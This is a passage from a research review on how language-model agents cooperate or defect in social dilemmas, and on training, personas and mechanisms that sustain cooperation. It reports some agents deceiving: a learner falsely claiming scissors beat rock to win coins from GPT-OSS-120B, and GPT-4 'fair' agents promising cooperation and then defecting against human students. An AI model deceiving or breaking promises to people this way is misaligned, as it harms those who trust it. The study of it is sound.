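*The Memory Curse* comes closest to such a measurement. It trained a model on text selected for a style of reasoning, then tested the model in four social dilemmas. The idea came from an earlier experiment in the same study, in which copies of seven open models played each other for up to 500 rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return.

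Showing the models more past rounds lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before each choice in the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. Some declines were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

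The content of the records mattered more than their length. In one test, the researchers still showed the models eighty rounds of the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B then cooperated 97% of the time instead of 7%, and GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 36% of the time instead of 3%. The researchers also counted words in the models' written reasoning. Where cooperation lasted, the models used more words about the future and fewer about past behavior and risk.

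To test whether this kind of reasoning supports cooperation, the researchers collected explanations that six models had written while playing the public goods game. Llama 3.3 70B scored 12,000 of them for how much they looked ahead, how coherent they were and how specifically they discussed earlier rounds. The researchers kept those with high scores, checked that forward-looking terms outnumbered reactive ones, and removed many that began alike. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the explanations. With eighty visible rounds, its cooperation rates changed as follows:

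| Game | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% | +49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% | +14.7 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | +79.3 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% | +65.2 |

The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming hardly changed. Its cooperation in the traveler's dilemma was less reliable than the table suggests. With 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds, between 12% and 25% of runs collapsed into defection.

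The researchers never selected explanations by the move they led to, yet 98% of the selected ones ended in cooperation. In the public goods game with eighty visible rounds, five of the seven models cooperated only 4% to 53% of the time. Selecting for a style of reasoning therefore also selected for cooperative moves, and the filter may have kept mostly explanations from models that nearly always cooperated. Mistral-7B could have learned to think about the future, or just to cooperate and write suitable reasons.

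The success in other games rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the model just memorized a label, because the cooperative action had a different label in the traveler's dilemma than in the training data. But a general habit of picking whichever action helps the group would have transferred equally well. To distinguish this habit from the first explanation, the researchers could train another copy on equally cooperative explanations that appeal to fairness and never mention the future.

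Researchers could also tell the trained model that another round is unlikely. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round must be at least one half to sustain cooperation. At a chance of 10%, a model whose choices depend on future earnings should therefore mostly defect, while one that has only learned to cooperate would keep cooperating.

The trained model's results also come from games against copies of itself. Two unconditional cooperators would reach 100%, and so would two tit-for-tat players, so the scores don't show how the model would play against a defector. Over ten rounds against one, it might earn 9 points, as a tit-for-tat player would, or none, as an unconditional cooperator would. The researchers describe the training as a way to test their explanation, not as a practical fix.

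### Rewarding moral choices

A developer can also calculate training examples instead of selecting them from what people or models did. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of choices. Such data contains no human defection to remove, but the model's choices can only be as sensible as the formula used to calculate the examples.

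Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used rewards instead of examples. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator nothing. The model saw only the previous round, and the prompt called the two choices "action1" and "action2". In the main experiments, its opponent was either a tit-for-tat program or another copy learning at the same time. These were the results of training against tit-for-tat:

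| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| A 3-point penalty for defecting after the opponent cooperated | Almost never to defect after cooperation |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the same penalty | To mix cooperation and defection, but avoid defecting after cooperation |

The first reward didn't even produce a good selfish player, since constant defection against tit-for-tat earns about 1 point a round and constant cooperation earns 3. The training seems to have credited each move with that round's points without accounting for how the opponent would respond.

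When Tennant and colleagues later tested the models against an opponent that moved at random, the models behaved quite differently depending on their moral reward. The model trained with only the penalty almost always cooperated after its opponent cooperated and mostly defected after its opponent defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, so the model should lose little to a constant defector. The model rewarded for the players' combined points cooperated whatever its opponent had done, so a defector could exploit it in every round. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also notes that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but easier for selfish agents to exploit.

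Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training transferred to four other two-player games, with the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4". Each model's choices followed much the same pattern as before. The model rewarded in training for the players' combined points mistakenly cooperated in one game where each player would get 4 points if both defected but only 1 if both cooperated.

Another test gives more reason to doubt the transfer. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action1" meant defecting, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the morally trained models did worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The models had apparently learned to choose a particular label or position. When the labels were "action3" and "action4", the models could have appeared to keep their values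 by treating the lower number as they had treated "action1".

The models also did less well when a prompt contained no payoffs. In one version, the choice was between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. The models' choices were then closer to random, although models trained on purely moral rewards still leaned toward cooperation. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that even the four new games were too similar to the training game to prove that the moral principles had generalized.

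A harder test could use games that no one has named or written about. To study existing models, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos randomly generated 48 neutrally worded games, six of which were social dilemmas. If researchers also shuffled the labels and the order of the payoffs in such games, a trained model could score well only by working out how its choices affect the other player.

### Rewarding reciprocity

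Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, set out to train models that cooperate but don't let others exploit them. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model play each other and each copy is rewarded for its own points. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began training with higher scores than mutual defection brings, but lost that advantage as training went on. So training on a game's rewards can make a model defect, even if it was fairly cooperative after learning from human text.

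The remedy that Piche and colleagues adapted, called Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit each move receives. A move's advantage is how much better things went after it than in comparable games. Let *A<sub>t</sub>* be the model's own advantage in round *t*, and *B<sub>t</sub>* its partner's. The credit for the model's move is

*A<sub>t</sub>* + βγ*B<sub>t</sub>* × (γ*A<sub>t−1</sub>* + γ²*A<sub>t−2</sub>* + …),

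where β sets the strength of the added term and γ gives less weight to distant rounds. If the model has been doing well, the expression in parentheses is positive, and the model gets extra credit for moves that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the sign flips and the same moves lose credit.

Suppose that cooperating in the second round costs the model 1 unit of advantage and brings its partner 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. If the model's advantage in the first round was 1, the credit for cooperating is

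−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.2,

so training makes cooperation in that situation more likely. If its first-round advantage was −1, the credit is −2.2, and training makes cooperation less likely. The model thus learns to return good treatment and to punish bad treatment, without anyone showing it examples of either.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way against current and earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperated with copies of itself and with opponents that always cooperated. Against opponents that always defected, it lost only the first round, as tit-for-tat does.

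A harder game, Trust-and-Split, involved messages and private information. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only their own hand in rock-paper-scissors, and the winning hand determines who values the coins more. The pair earns most if both tell the truth about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes everything. That is worth 50 points each per round on average, compared with 27.5 for an even split. The table shows average points per round:

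| Training | With itself | Against a greedy player | Earned by the greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for its own points (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The model rewarded for both players' points did best with models trained the same way and worst against a greedy opponent. Tennant and colleagues' model, which had the same type of reward, also cooperated whatever its opponent did. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost very little to greedy players.

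The models had learned to cooperate with partners who would punish them, but also to take some advantage of those who wouldn't. Paired with the cooperators in Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. In a related bargaining game, they earned 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 103.

Piche and colleagues also trained new models against a fixed opponent. In Trust-and-Split, the learner found ways to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at a low reasoning setting. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and gave up coins. The learner found no way to exploit a model trained with Advantage Alignment, and ended up cooperating with it. This is a much tougher test than playing a program that always defects, because the learner could search for weaknesses.

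The method is not yet dependable. In each of the two bargaining games, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the Trust-and-Split settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's answers became garbled. They also trained a separate model for each game, so there is no evidence that reciprocity learned in one game would carry over to another.

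All three games had two players, which makes retaliation simple. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone who contributed. Fehr and Gächter's participants could avoid this problem by reducing one member's earnings at a time. A model trained only to answer defection with defection might make cooperation collapse faster in a larger group.

### Would the cooperation last?

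Developers often train a model again after correcting its behavior, for example to improve its programming or adapt it to a customer's work. Only the experiments with text about AI tested whether their effects survive further training. Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same post-training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples still made bad choices in only 9% of scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on unfiltered data. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles persisted through reinforcement learning.

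That later training was fairly gentle, since it aimed at helpful and harmless answers and did not reward misconduct. Training an agent to earn as much as possible in a social dilemma would directly discourage cooperation. The models that Piche and colleagues rewarded for their own points had already been through ordinary assistant training, which did not prevent them from defecting.

Tennant and colleagues rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then gave them moral rewards for another 500. In later tests, these models played much like those that had received only moral rewards. This suggests that moral rewards can correct a selfish model, but also that new rewards can quickly replace an old strategy. They didn't try the reverse order, with the moral rewards first.

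Some developers may not want the cooperation to last. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, point out that moral fine-tuning depends on model providers' willingness to do it, and that pressure to earn more in one-shot dilemmas tends to produce defection. A company whose agent could profit from defecting would have a reason to train the cooperation away. It would have less reason if the agent often met partners that reciprocate, because defecting would then cost the company money, just as it lowered the payoff of the learner facing Advantage Alignment.

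## Can instructions and personas make a model cooperate?

Instructions and personas can often make a model cooperate, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, the game and details as small as the units of the payoffs. Conditioning means steering a trained model through its input, without further training, for example by telling it to play as a philanthropist.

### Choosing among learned characters

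A model that has learned to predict many kinds of people needs clues about which kind it is predicting. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, describe a language model as able to play many characters, with the prompt selecting one. They treat the helpful assistant as just another character. Marks and colleagues think post-training also selects a character, but a prompt's selection lasts only while the prompt stays in the conversation.

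In the earlier example with two types of player, who cooperate 90% and 10% of the time, a model that knows nothing about a player predicts 50%. Suppose a description makes it 90% likely that the player is the cooperative type. The prediction then rises to

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

The model has only given more weight to some of the people it had already learned about. In this example, no description could raise the cooperation rate above 90%, because nobody in the records cooperated more often than that. A language model can combine traits more freely, but it must still have learned what a word like "selfless" implies for a choice between two options in a game.

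### Philanthropists and equities traders

Phelps and Russell tested this with three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote three prompts for each of five groups and combined each with 30 random formatting variations, such as capital letters or the order of the options. This gave 450 simulated participants. Each played six-round prisoner's dilemmas and a one-shot dictator game.

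| Group | One of its three characters | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Selfless philanthropist | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | Diplomatic negotiator | 62% | 38% |
| Control | Helpful assistant | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | Shrewd businessperson | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | Ruthless equities trader | 34% | 3% |

On average, the models cooperated most when asked to cooperate and least when asked to compete. But in the prisoner's dilemma, asking for cooperation raised the cooperation rate by only 6 percentage points over the rate with neither instruction, while asking for competition lowered it by 22.

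The models followed the prompts less well in their strategy. Phelps and Russell expected the altruistic characters to cooperate whatever their partner did. Only the newest version came close, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. The two older versions cooperated less with defectors. The selfish characters should have nearly always defected, but in the older versions they often cooperated with partners who cooperated.

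The cooperative characters were supposed to behave roughly like tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more with partners who opened by cooperating. But they cooperated about equally often with a partner who always defected and with a tit-for-tat partner who opened with a defection. The tit-for-tat partner would have started cooperating as soon as they did, so a player who understood reciprocity should have treated the two differently.

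Personas still affect newer models. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues gave personalities to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and an agreeable personality led all three to cooperate.

### Telling agents that they are friends

A prompt can describe a relationship instead of a character. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added such descriptions to the GovSim fishery. In one version, every agent's prompt rated how all the agents felt about each other, from −1 (hostility) to 1 (affection). Other versions described how much the agents trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. The relationships were always mutual and never changed.

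Shen and colleagues gave each group a score out of 100, based mostly on how long the fishery survived and how rarely agents overfished. The table shows how much higher groups of three scored with entirely positive relationships than with entirely negative ones:

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
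| Qwen3 32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

With only five runs per condition, Qwen's results for attitude and influence could be chance, but the other ten differences are unlikely to be.

These figures are differences between friends and enemies. Shen and colleagues also compared friendly relationships with no mention of relationships, and friendliness helped much less reliably. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same whether it was told the players were friends or told nothing, so most of its 80-point difference probably came from hostility lowering its score. Llama gained as much as 41 points from friendliness in one arrangement, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen gained in some arrangements and lost in others.

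Telling groups of three that their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that a neutral description has no effect. Perhaps saying that nobody likes or dislikes anybody sounds cold because people rarely say it.

Unlike the universalization hint, these descriptions didn't include how much the agents could safely catch, so they can't have worked by correcting the agents' arithmetic. But because every agent knew about the relationships, the descriptions may have changed both how generous each agent was and what it expected of the others. Researchers could separate these effects by describing the friendship to only one agent and checking whether it still limited its catch.

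### Conditioning by accident

Any part of a prompt can influence how a model behaves, including parts that nobody meant as an instruction. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran a public goods game in English and in Vietnamese. Three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large played ten rounds, keeping or contributing 10 units in each. In both languages, 40% to 60% contributed at first. Contributions then declined, but they fell faster and ended lower in Vietnamese.

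The prompt's language affected some models more than others. When told to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed far more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may carry clearer cues about fairness, but they didn't test this. A model may also understand one version less well. In a prisoner's dilemma with small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to try to increase its penalties when it played in Vietnamese.

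Some of the same researchers later changed something that should make no difference at all. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. At λ = 1, two cooperators got 2 each and two defectors 6 each, while a lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator 10. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating costs a player

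λ(4 − 2*p*)

more in expected penalties than defecting. This is positive for every λ above zero, so changing λ never changes which choice is better. It is like stating the same prices in cents instead of dollars.

All five models nevertheless changed their play. Each agent had also been told either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told to be cooperative:

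| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Effect of the cooperative persona, λ of 0.1 or less | Effect of the cooperative persona, λ of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

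At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at the larger scales too. People also react to the size of the stakes, but usually modestly and mostly in the same direction within a given game.

A model could produce this reversal by mistaking the penalties for rewards. Cooperating would then seem to earn a higher score whatever its partner did (10 instead of 6 if the partner defected, 2 instead of 0 if the partner cooperated), so a selfish player should cooperate. Mutual defection, at 6 each, would also seem better for the pair than mutual cooperation, at 2 each. A model could therefore follow its persona and still appear to do the opposite.

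The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake more likely, because they listed penalties but told the models to maximize a reward. But they can't fully explain it, because even a complete reversal in those two languages, with no effect in the other three, would average −40 points, and Qwen's average was −68. Han, Huynh and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the way models represent fractions, but their experiment can't separate them.

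Most of the cooperation rates in earlier sections were measured in a single language with a single set of payoffs, so they may partly reflect those choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should also vary how they write the personas, describe the game and present past rounds before drawing conclusions about a model.

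### Resembling people and cooperating

Some researchers use personas to get a model to cooperate, while others use them to get it to behave like particular people, including when those people defect.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, worked on the second problem. One language model read records of how people had played and scored each person from 0 to 10 on various habits, citing the evidence. Another model received these profiles and played the same type of game under new rules. Na and colleagues then compared the results with those of new human participants. They used three types of game:

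- repeated public goods games, some with communication, rewards or punishment;
- bargaining games in which three people trade chips without knowing what the chips are worth to each other;
- 11–20 games, in which two players each request a number and, in the classic version, get that amount plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other.

They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to shift the simulated outcomes to make them match the human ones. If *D* is this distance, the score is

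100 × (*D*<sub>reference</sub> − *D*) / (*D*<sub>reference</sub> − *D*<sub>human</sub>).

The reference is an uninformed simulation, such as one that picks moves at random, and *D*<sub>human</sub> is the typical distance between two samples of people. A score of 0 means the simulation is no better than the uninformed one, and 100 means it is as close to the human data as another sample of people would be.

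| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | Full profile | Best single habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 77.5 |
| 11–20 | 12.2 | 37.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 |

Giving the model one well-chosen habit worked at least as well as giving it a full profile, but the habit had to suit the game. Sensitivity to payoffs, the best habit for the 11–20 game, lowered the public goods score to −68, much worse than the score with no profile.

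The scores also describe groups, not individuals. In the 11–20 games, the profiles improved predictions of the overall spread of requests but worsened predictions for each set of payoffs. Binz and colleagues likewise found that adding people's demographic and questionnaire data to prompts barely improved predictions of their individual responses.

In the public goods games, the most useful habit to include in a profile was cutting one's contributions after others free-ride or otherwise behave badly. Someone who gave 20, 20 and 18 tokens, then only 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8 out of 10 for this habit. It helps make contributions collapse in human groups, so a developer should include it if the model is meant to resemble people, but probably not if the goal is steady contributions. Information about how readily people promised to contribute made the simulations less accurate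 than having no profile.

A prompt that makes a model cooperate can also make it less like a person. When prompted to be altruistic, the newest GPT-3.5 model mostly kept cooperating even with partners who always defected, which most people don't do. Phelps and Russell point out that real participants don't fall neatly into categories such as purely altruistic or purely selfish.

Such unconditional cooperation is easy to exploit. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave a small Llama model 16 personalities and had them play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Some personalities kept cooperating with others that took advantage of them, and earned the lowest payoff. An instruction to reciprocate would suit a developer better than an instruction to be kind, if the model can follow it. The GPT-3.5 negotiators did so only partly.

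### Selfish prompts and long games

Anyone who can prompt a model to cooperate can usually prompt it to defect too. In Huynh and colleagues' public goods game, a selfish persona cut contributions to zero in GPT-4o, about 1% in Mistral Large and about 2% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in both languages. All three models had been post-trained, but this gave almost no protection against a prompt to free-ride. A cooperative persona worked less reliably, and some agents given one still stopped contributing.

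A persona could also lose its influence as a game goes on, because the model sees more of its own moves. In the example with two types of player, the description made it 90% likely that the player was cooperative. If the model then defects once, that probability drops to 50%. After a second defection it is 10%, and the chance that the model cooperates next is only 18%, even though the description is still in the prompt. A run of cooperative moves would strengthen the persona's effect in the same way.

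Some evidence suggests that models are prone to this. In Han, Huynh and colleagues' games, all five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Huynh and colleagues repeated the persona in the prompt every round, and contributions still declined, so the decline can't simply be because the persona was too far back in the text. But the models also had information about when the game would end and about others' defections, and either could have caused the decline. Huynh and colleagues' games lasted ten rounds and Phelps and Russell's only six, too few to show whether a persona would keep affecting choices over hundreds of rounds.

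## What follows for AI that draws on or manages shared resources?

An AI system can take one of three roles toward a shared resource. A consumer draws on it for one user, like an agent that books time on a shared computer or charges an electric car. An allocator divides the resource among users, for instance by rationing water from a reservoir. An adviser tells people how to act or judges what they did, for instance by saying whether a farmer was wrong to refuse a neighbor water.

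An AI that copied people's defection would cause a different problem in each role. As a consumer of a shared resource, it would take too much. As an allocator, it would use none of the resource itself, but its rules could reward users who take too much. As an adviser, it could change which selfish acts people excuse.

### Cases outside the laboratory

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's government, describes how agents that draw on a shared resource could exhaust it. In its example, a company gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid online service. Each agent finishes its own task sooner by using the service freely, so the credits run out early and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. Reid and colleagues expect the same problem among agents that draw on a reservoir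 or a power line, but their evidence for this comes from GovSim, the simulated fishery.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of overuse, in which crawlers, programs that download web pages, competed to collect training data for language models from small code-hosting sites. They sent so many requests that some sites went down. This was a tragedy of the commons in computing capacity, but it doesn't show that a language model chose to defect, since a crawler's operator normally decides how many requests it sends.

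Evidence on how language models choose in social dilemmas still comes mainly from games and simulations. These are most useful for comparing rules, because researchers can give the same models the same dilemma under different rules and see what changes.

### Consumers working for different users

Tewolde and colleagues made such a comparison in CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. Every combination of models played, and the prompt told each model to maximize its own points.

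In the unmodified one-shot games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. Students cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so the newer models were not copying people. The instruction to maximize points probably contributed, but many users would give a consumer agent a similar one.

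Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players met again with a probability of 80% and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players changed partners every round and saw how their new partner had recently behaved. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediator:** Players could hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew.
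- **Contract:** Players could agree to pay each other depending on what they did.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. Simple proposals are enough, as CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma shows. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If a mediator cooperates for both players when both delegate, but defects for anyone who delegates alone, delegating is never worse than acting for yourself. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for yourself. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which is also the best you could do on your own.

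A contract could instead require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5 points, leaving each with 1.5. You would then get 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1.5 by defecting, while against a defector you would get 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation becomes the dominant choice, even for a player who cares only about points.

The next table shows the models' payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of selection. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common, as if users kept switching to more successful agents.

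| Mechanism | Equal shares of all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection eliminated the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favored cooperative agents and raised payoffs, because defecting no longer gave an agent a higher payoff. Under those conditions, a company choosing the most profitable agent would tend to choose a cooperative one.

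The order of the mechanisms is less certain than it looks in the table. Each combination of models played only three times, and the margin of error is 14 points for repetition and 8 for mediators, so these two could easily change places. Selection also changed only how common each of the six models was. None of them had been built to exploit a contract or a mediator, and an agent built to do so might have done well.

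The poor results for reputation matter most for agents that deal with strangers online. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. When a partner had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. A public record of each agent's past use may therefore do little to protect a resource unless something else rewards restraint.

Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. When all six models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning scored 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it was sometimes too generous.

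For a shared computing cluster, a contract could be a charge for heavy use, and a mediator could be a scheduler that runs everyone's jobs. Reid and colleagues recommend prices and quotas, along with automatic brakes that slow or pause all use when the total gets too high. They doubt that voluntary restraint can work, because an organization whose agents hold back will lose out to others whose agents don't.

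They also advise keeping the trigger for these brakes secret so that agents can't game it. But in GovSim, some models preserved the fishery only when told the sustainable catch. An operator could get both benefits by publishing each agent's quota and hiding only the emergency trigger.

Cooperation among users of a shared resource isn't always good for everyone else. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations, where profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. Agents that learn to restrain themselves together might likewise hold back from competing, at their customers' expense.

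### Larger groups of consumers

CoopEval's games had two or three players, but thousands of agents may share an online service. Willis and colleagues tested larger groups by asking three inexpensive models to write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The prompt asked for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. The programs could play without further calls to the model, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256.

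They then simulated 512 users who could see which model and attitude others had chosen and how well they were doing, and who tended to copy those who earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the group's total earnings ended up low.

Part of the reason is that contributors get back less of what they give in a larger group. In their public goods game, where contributions double, a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. The players were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a defector. As in CoopEval's unmodified games, nothing made restraint the better choice for an individual player, and imitating successful users made matters worse.

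### Sharing with people

People and AI agents will share many resources, such as roads. Wang, Song and colleagues cite traffic studies in which drivers were more likely to deny the right of way to self-driving cars than to other drivers. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), they tested what kind of agent could overcome this reluctance to cooperate with machines.

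The experiment involved 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round, and exchanged two messages with each partner before choosing. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own points, cooperative agents tried to help the human, and fair agents balanced both interests while slightly favoring their own. Half of the students knew whether their partners were human, while the rest knew only that a partner could be a human or an AI.

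Among students who knew what their partners were, those paired with fair agents cooperated about as much as those paired with people (the difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant). These students cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with cooperative agents than with people, and 0.97 less with selfish agents. The main results were the same when students didn't know what their partners were.

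Cooperative agents always kept their promises, and some students took advantage of that. Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, but students still made more agreements with them than with other people, and expected other students to cooperate with the fair agents. However, students broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people, so the fair agents' success may have come partly from reaching more agreements.

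Human cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke promises, but those agents also had a different persona and wrote different messages, so this doesn't show that agents should break promises. Wang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. They didn't test an agent that openly said "I'll cooperate if you do", which might work just as well without deceiving anyone.

The experiment does show that an agent can be so accommodating that both it and the group do worse. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Simulated players in a public goods game gradually adopted whatever earned them more, while AI agents replaced some of the other members of their groups. Hintze and Adami tried three policies for the agents.

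Players were no more willing to contribute when the agents always contributed. When players could set the agents' behavior, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Only agents that copied the player's behavior made players more cooperative.

The reason is easy to see from one player's position. Suppose the group has *k* other members, a share *ρ* of them copy you, and the pot is multiplied by *r*. If you contribute 1 unit, *ρk* others do so as well. The pot then pays out *r*(1 + *ρk*) more, of which you receive one part in *k* + 1. Contributing pays if

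*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(1 + *ρk*).

In a group of five where no one copies you, the multiplier must be at least 5 for you to recover your contribution. If two of the other four members copy you, about 1.7 is enough. If all four do, you gain by contributing at any multiplier above 1, so there is no longer a dilemma.

A model that accurately learns reciprocity from human data can still give the people around it too little reason to cooperate. A model that copies its partners' current behavior would give them more. In the Zurich public goods game, each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. If three perfect copiers matched your extra token, you would get back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 tokens. Three models that responded like the Zurich students would add far less. The students' average answers rose by 0.425 tokens for each token in the others' average, and your one token raises that average by only a third.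 The three models together would therefore add about 0.43 tokens, and you would get back 1.43 × 0.4 = 0.57, which is less than the token you put in.

The model also simplifies copying. Each agent copies one player in the same round, whereas a real agent would have to observe people first and decide whom to follow. If three agents in a group of five copied the average of two people, each person would control only half of the agents' response, and the necessary multiplier would rise from 1.25 to 2. Hintze and Adami's study had no human participants, so it can't show how quickly people would notice that an agent was copying them.

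### Allocators and default settings

For an allocator, the main question is how its rules affect what people do. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends Koster and colleagues' idea of a trained planner to networks, where members can belong to several overlapping pools. A rural irrigation system might have this structure, with some farms connected to many channels and others to one.

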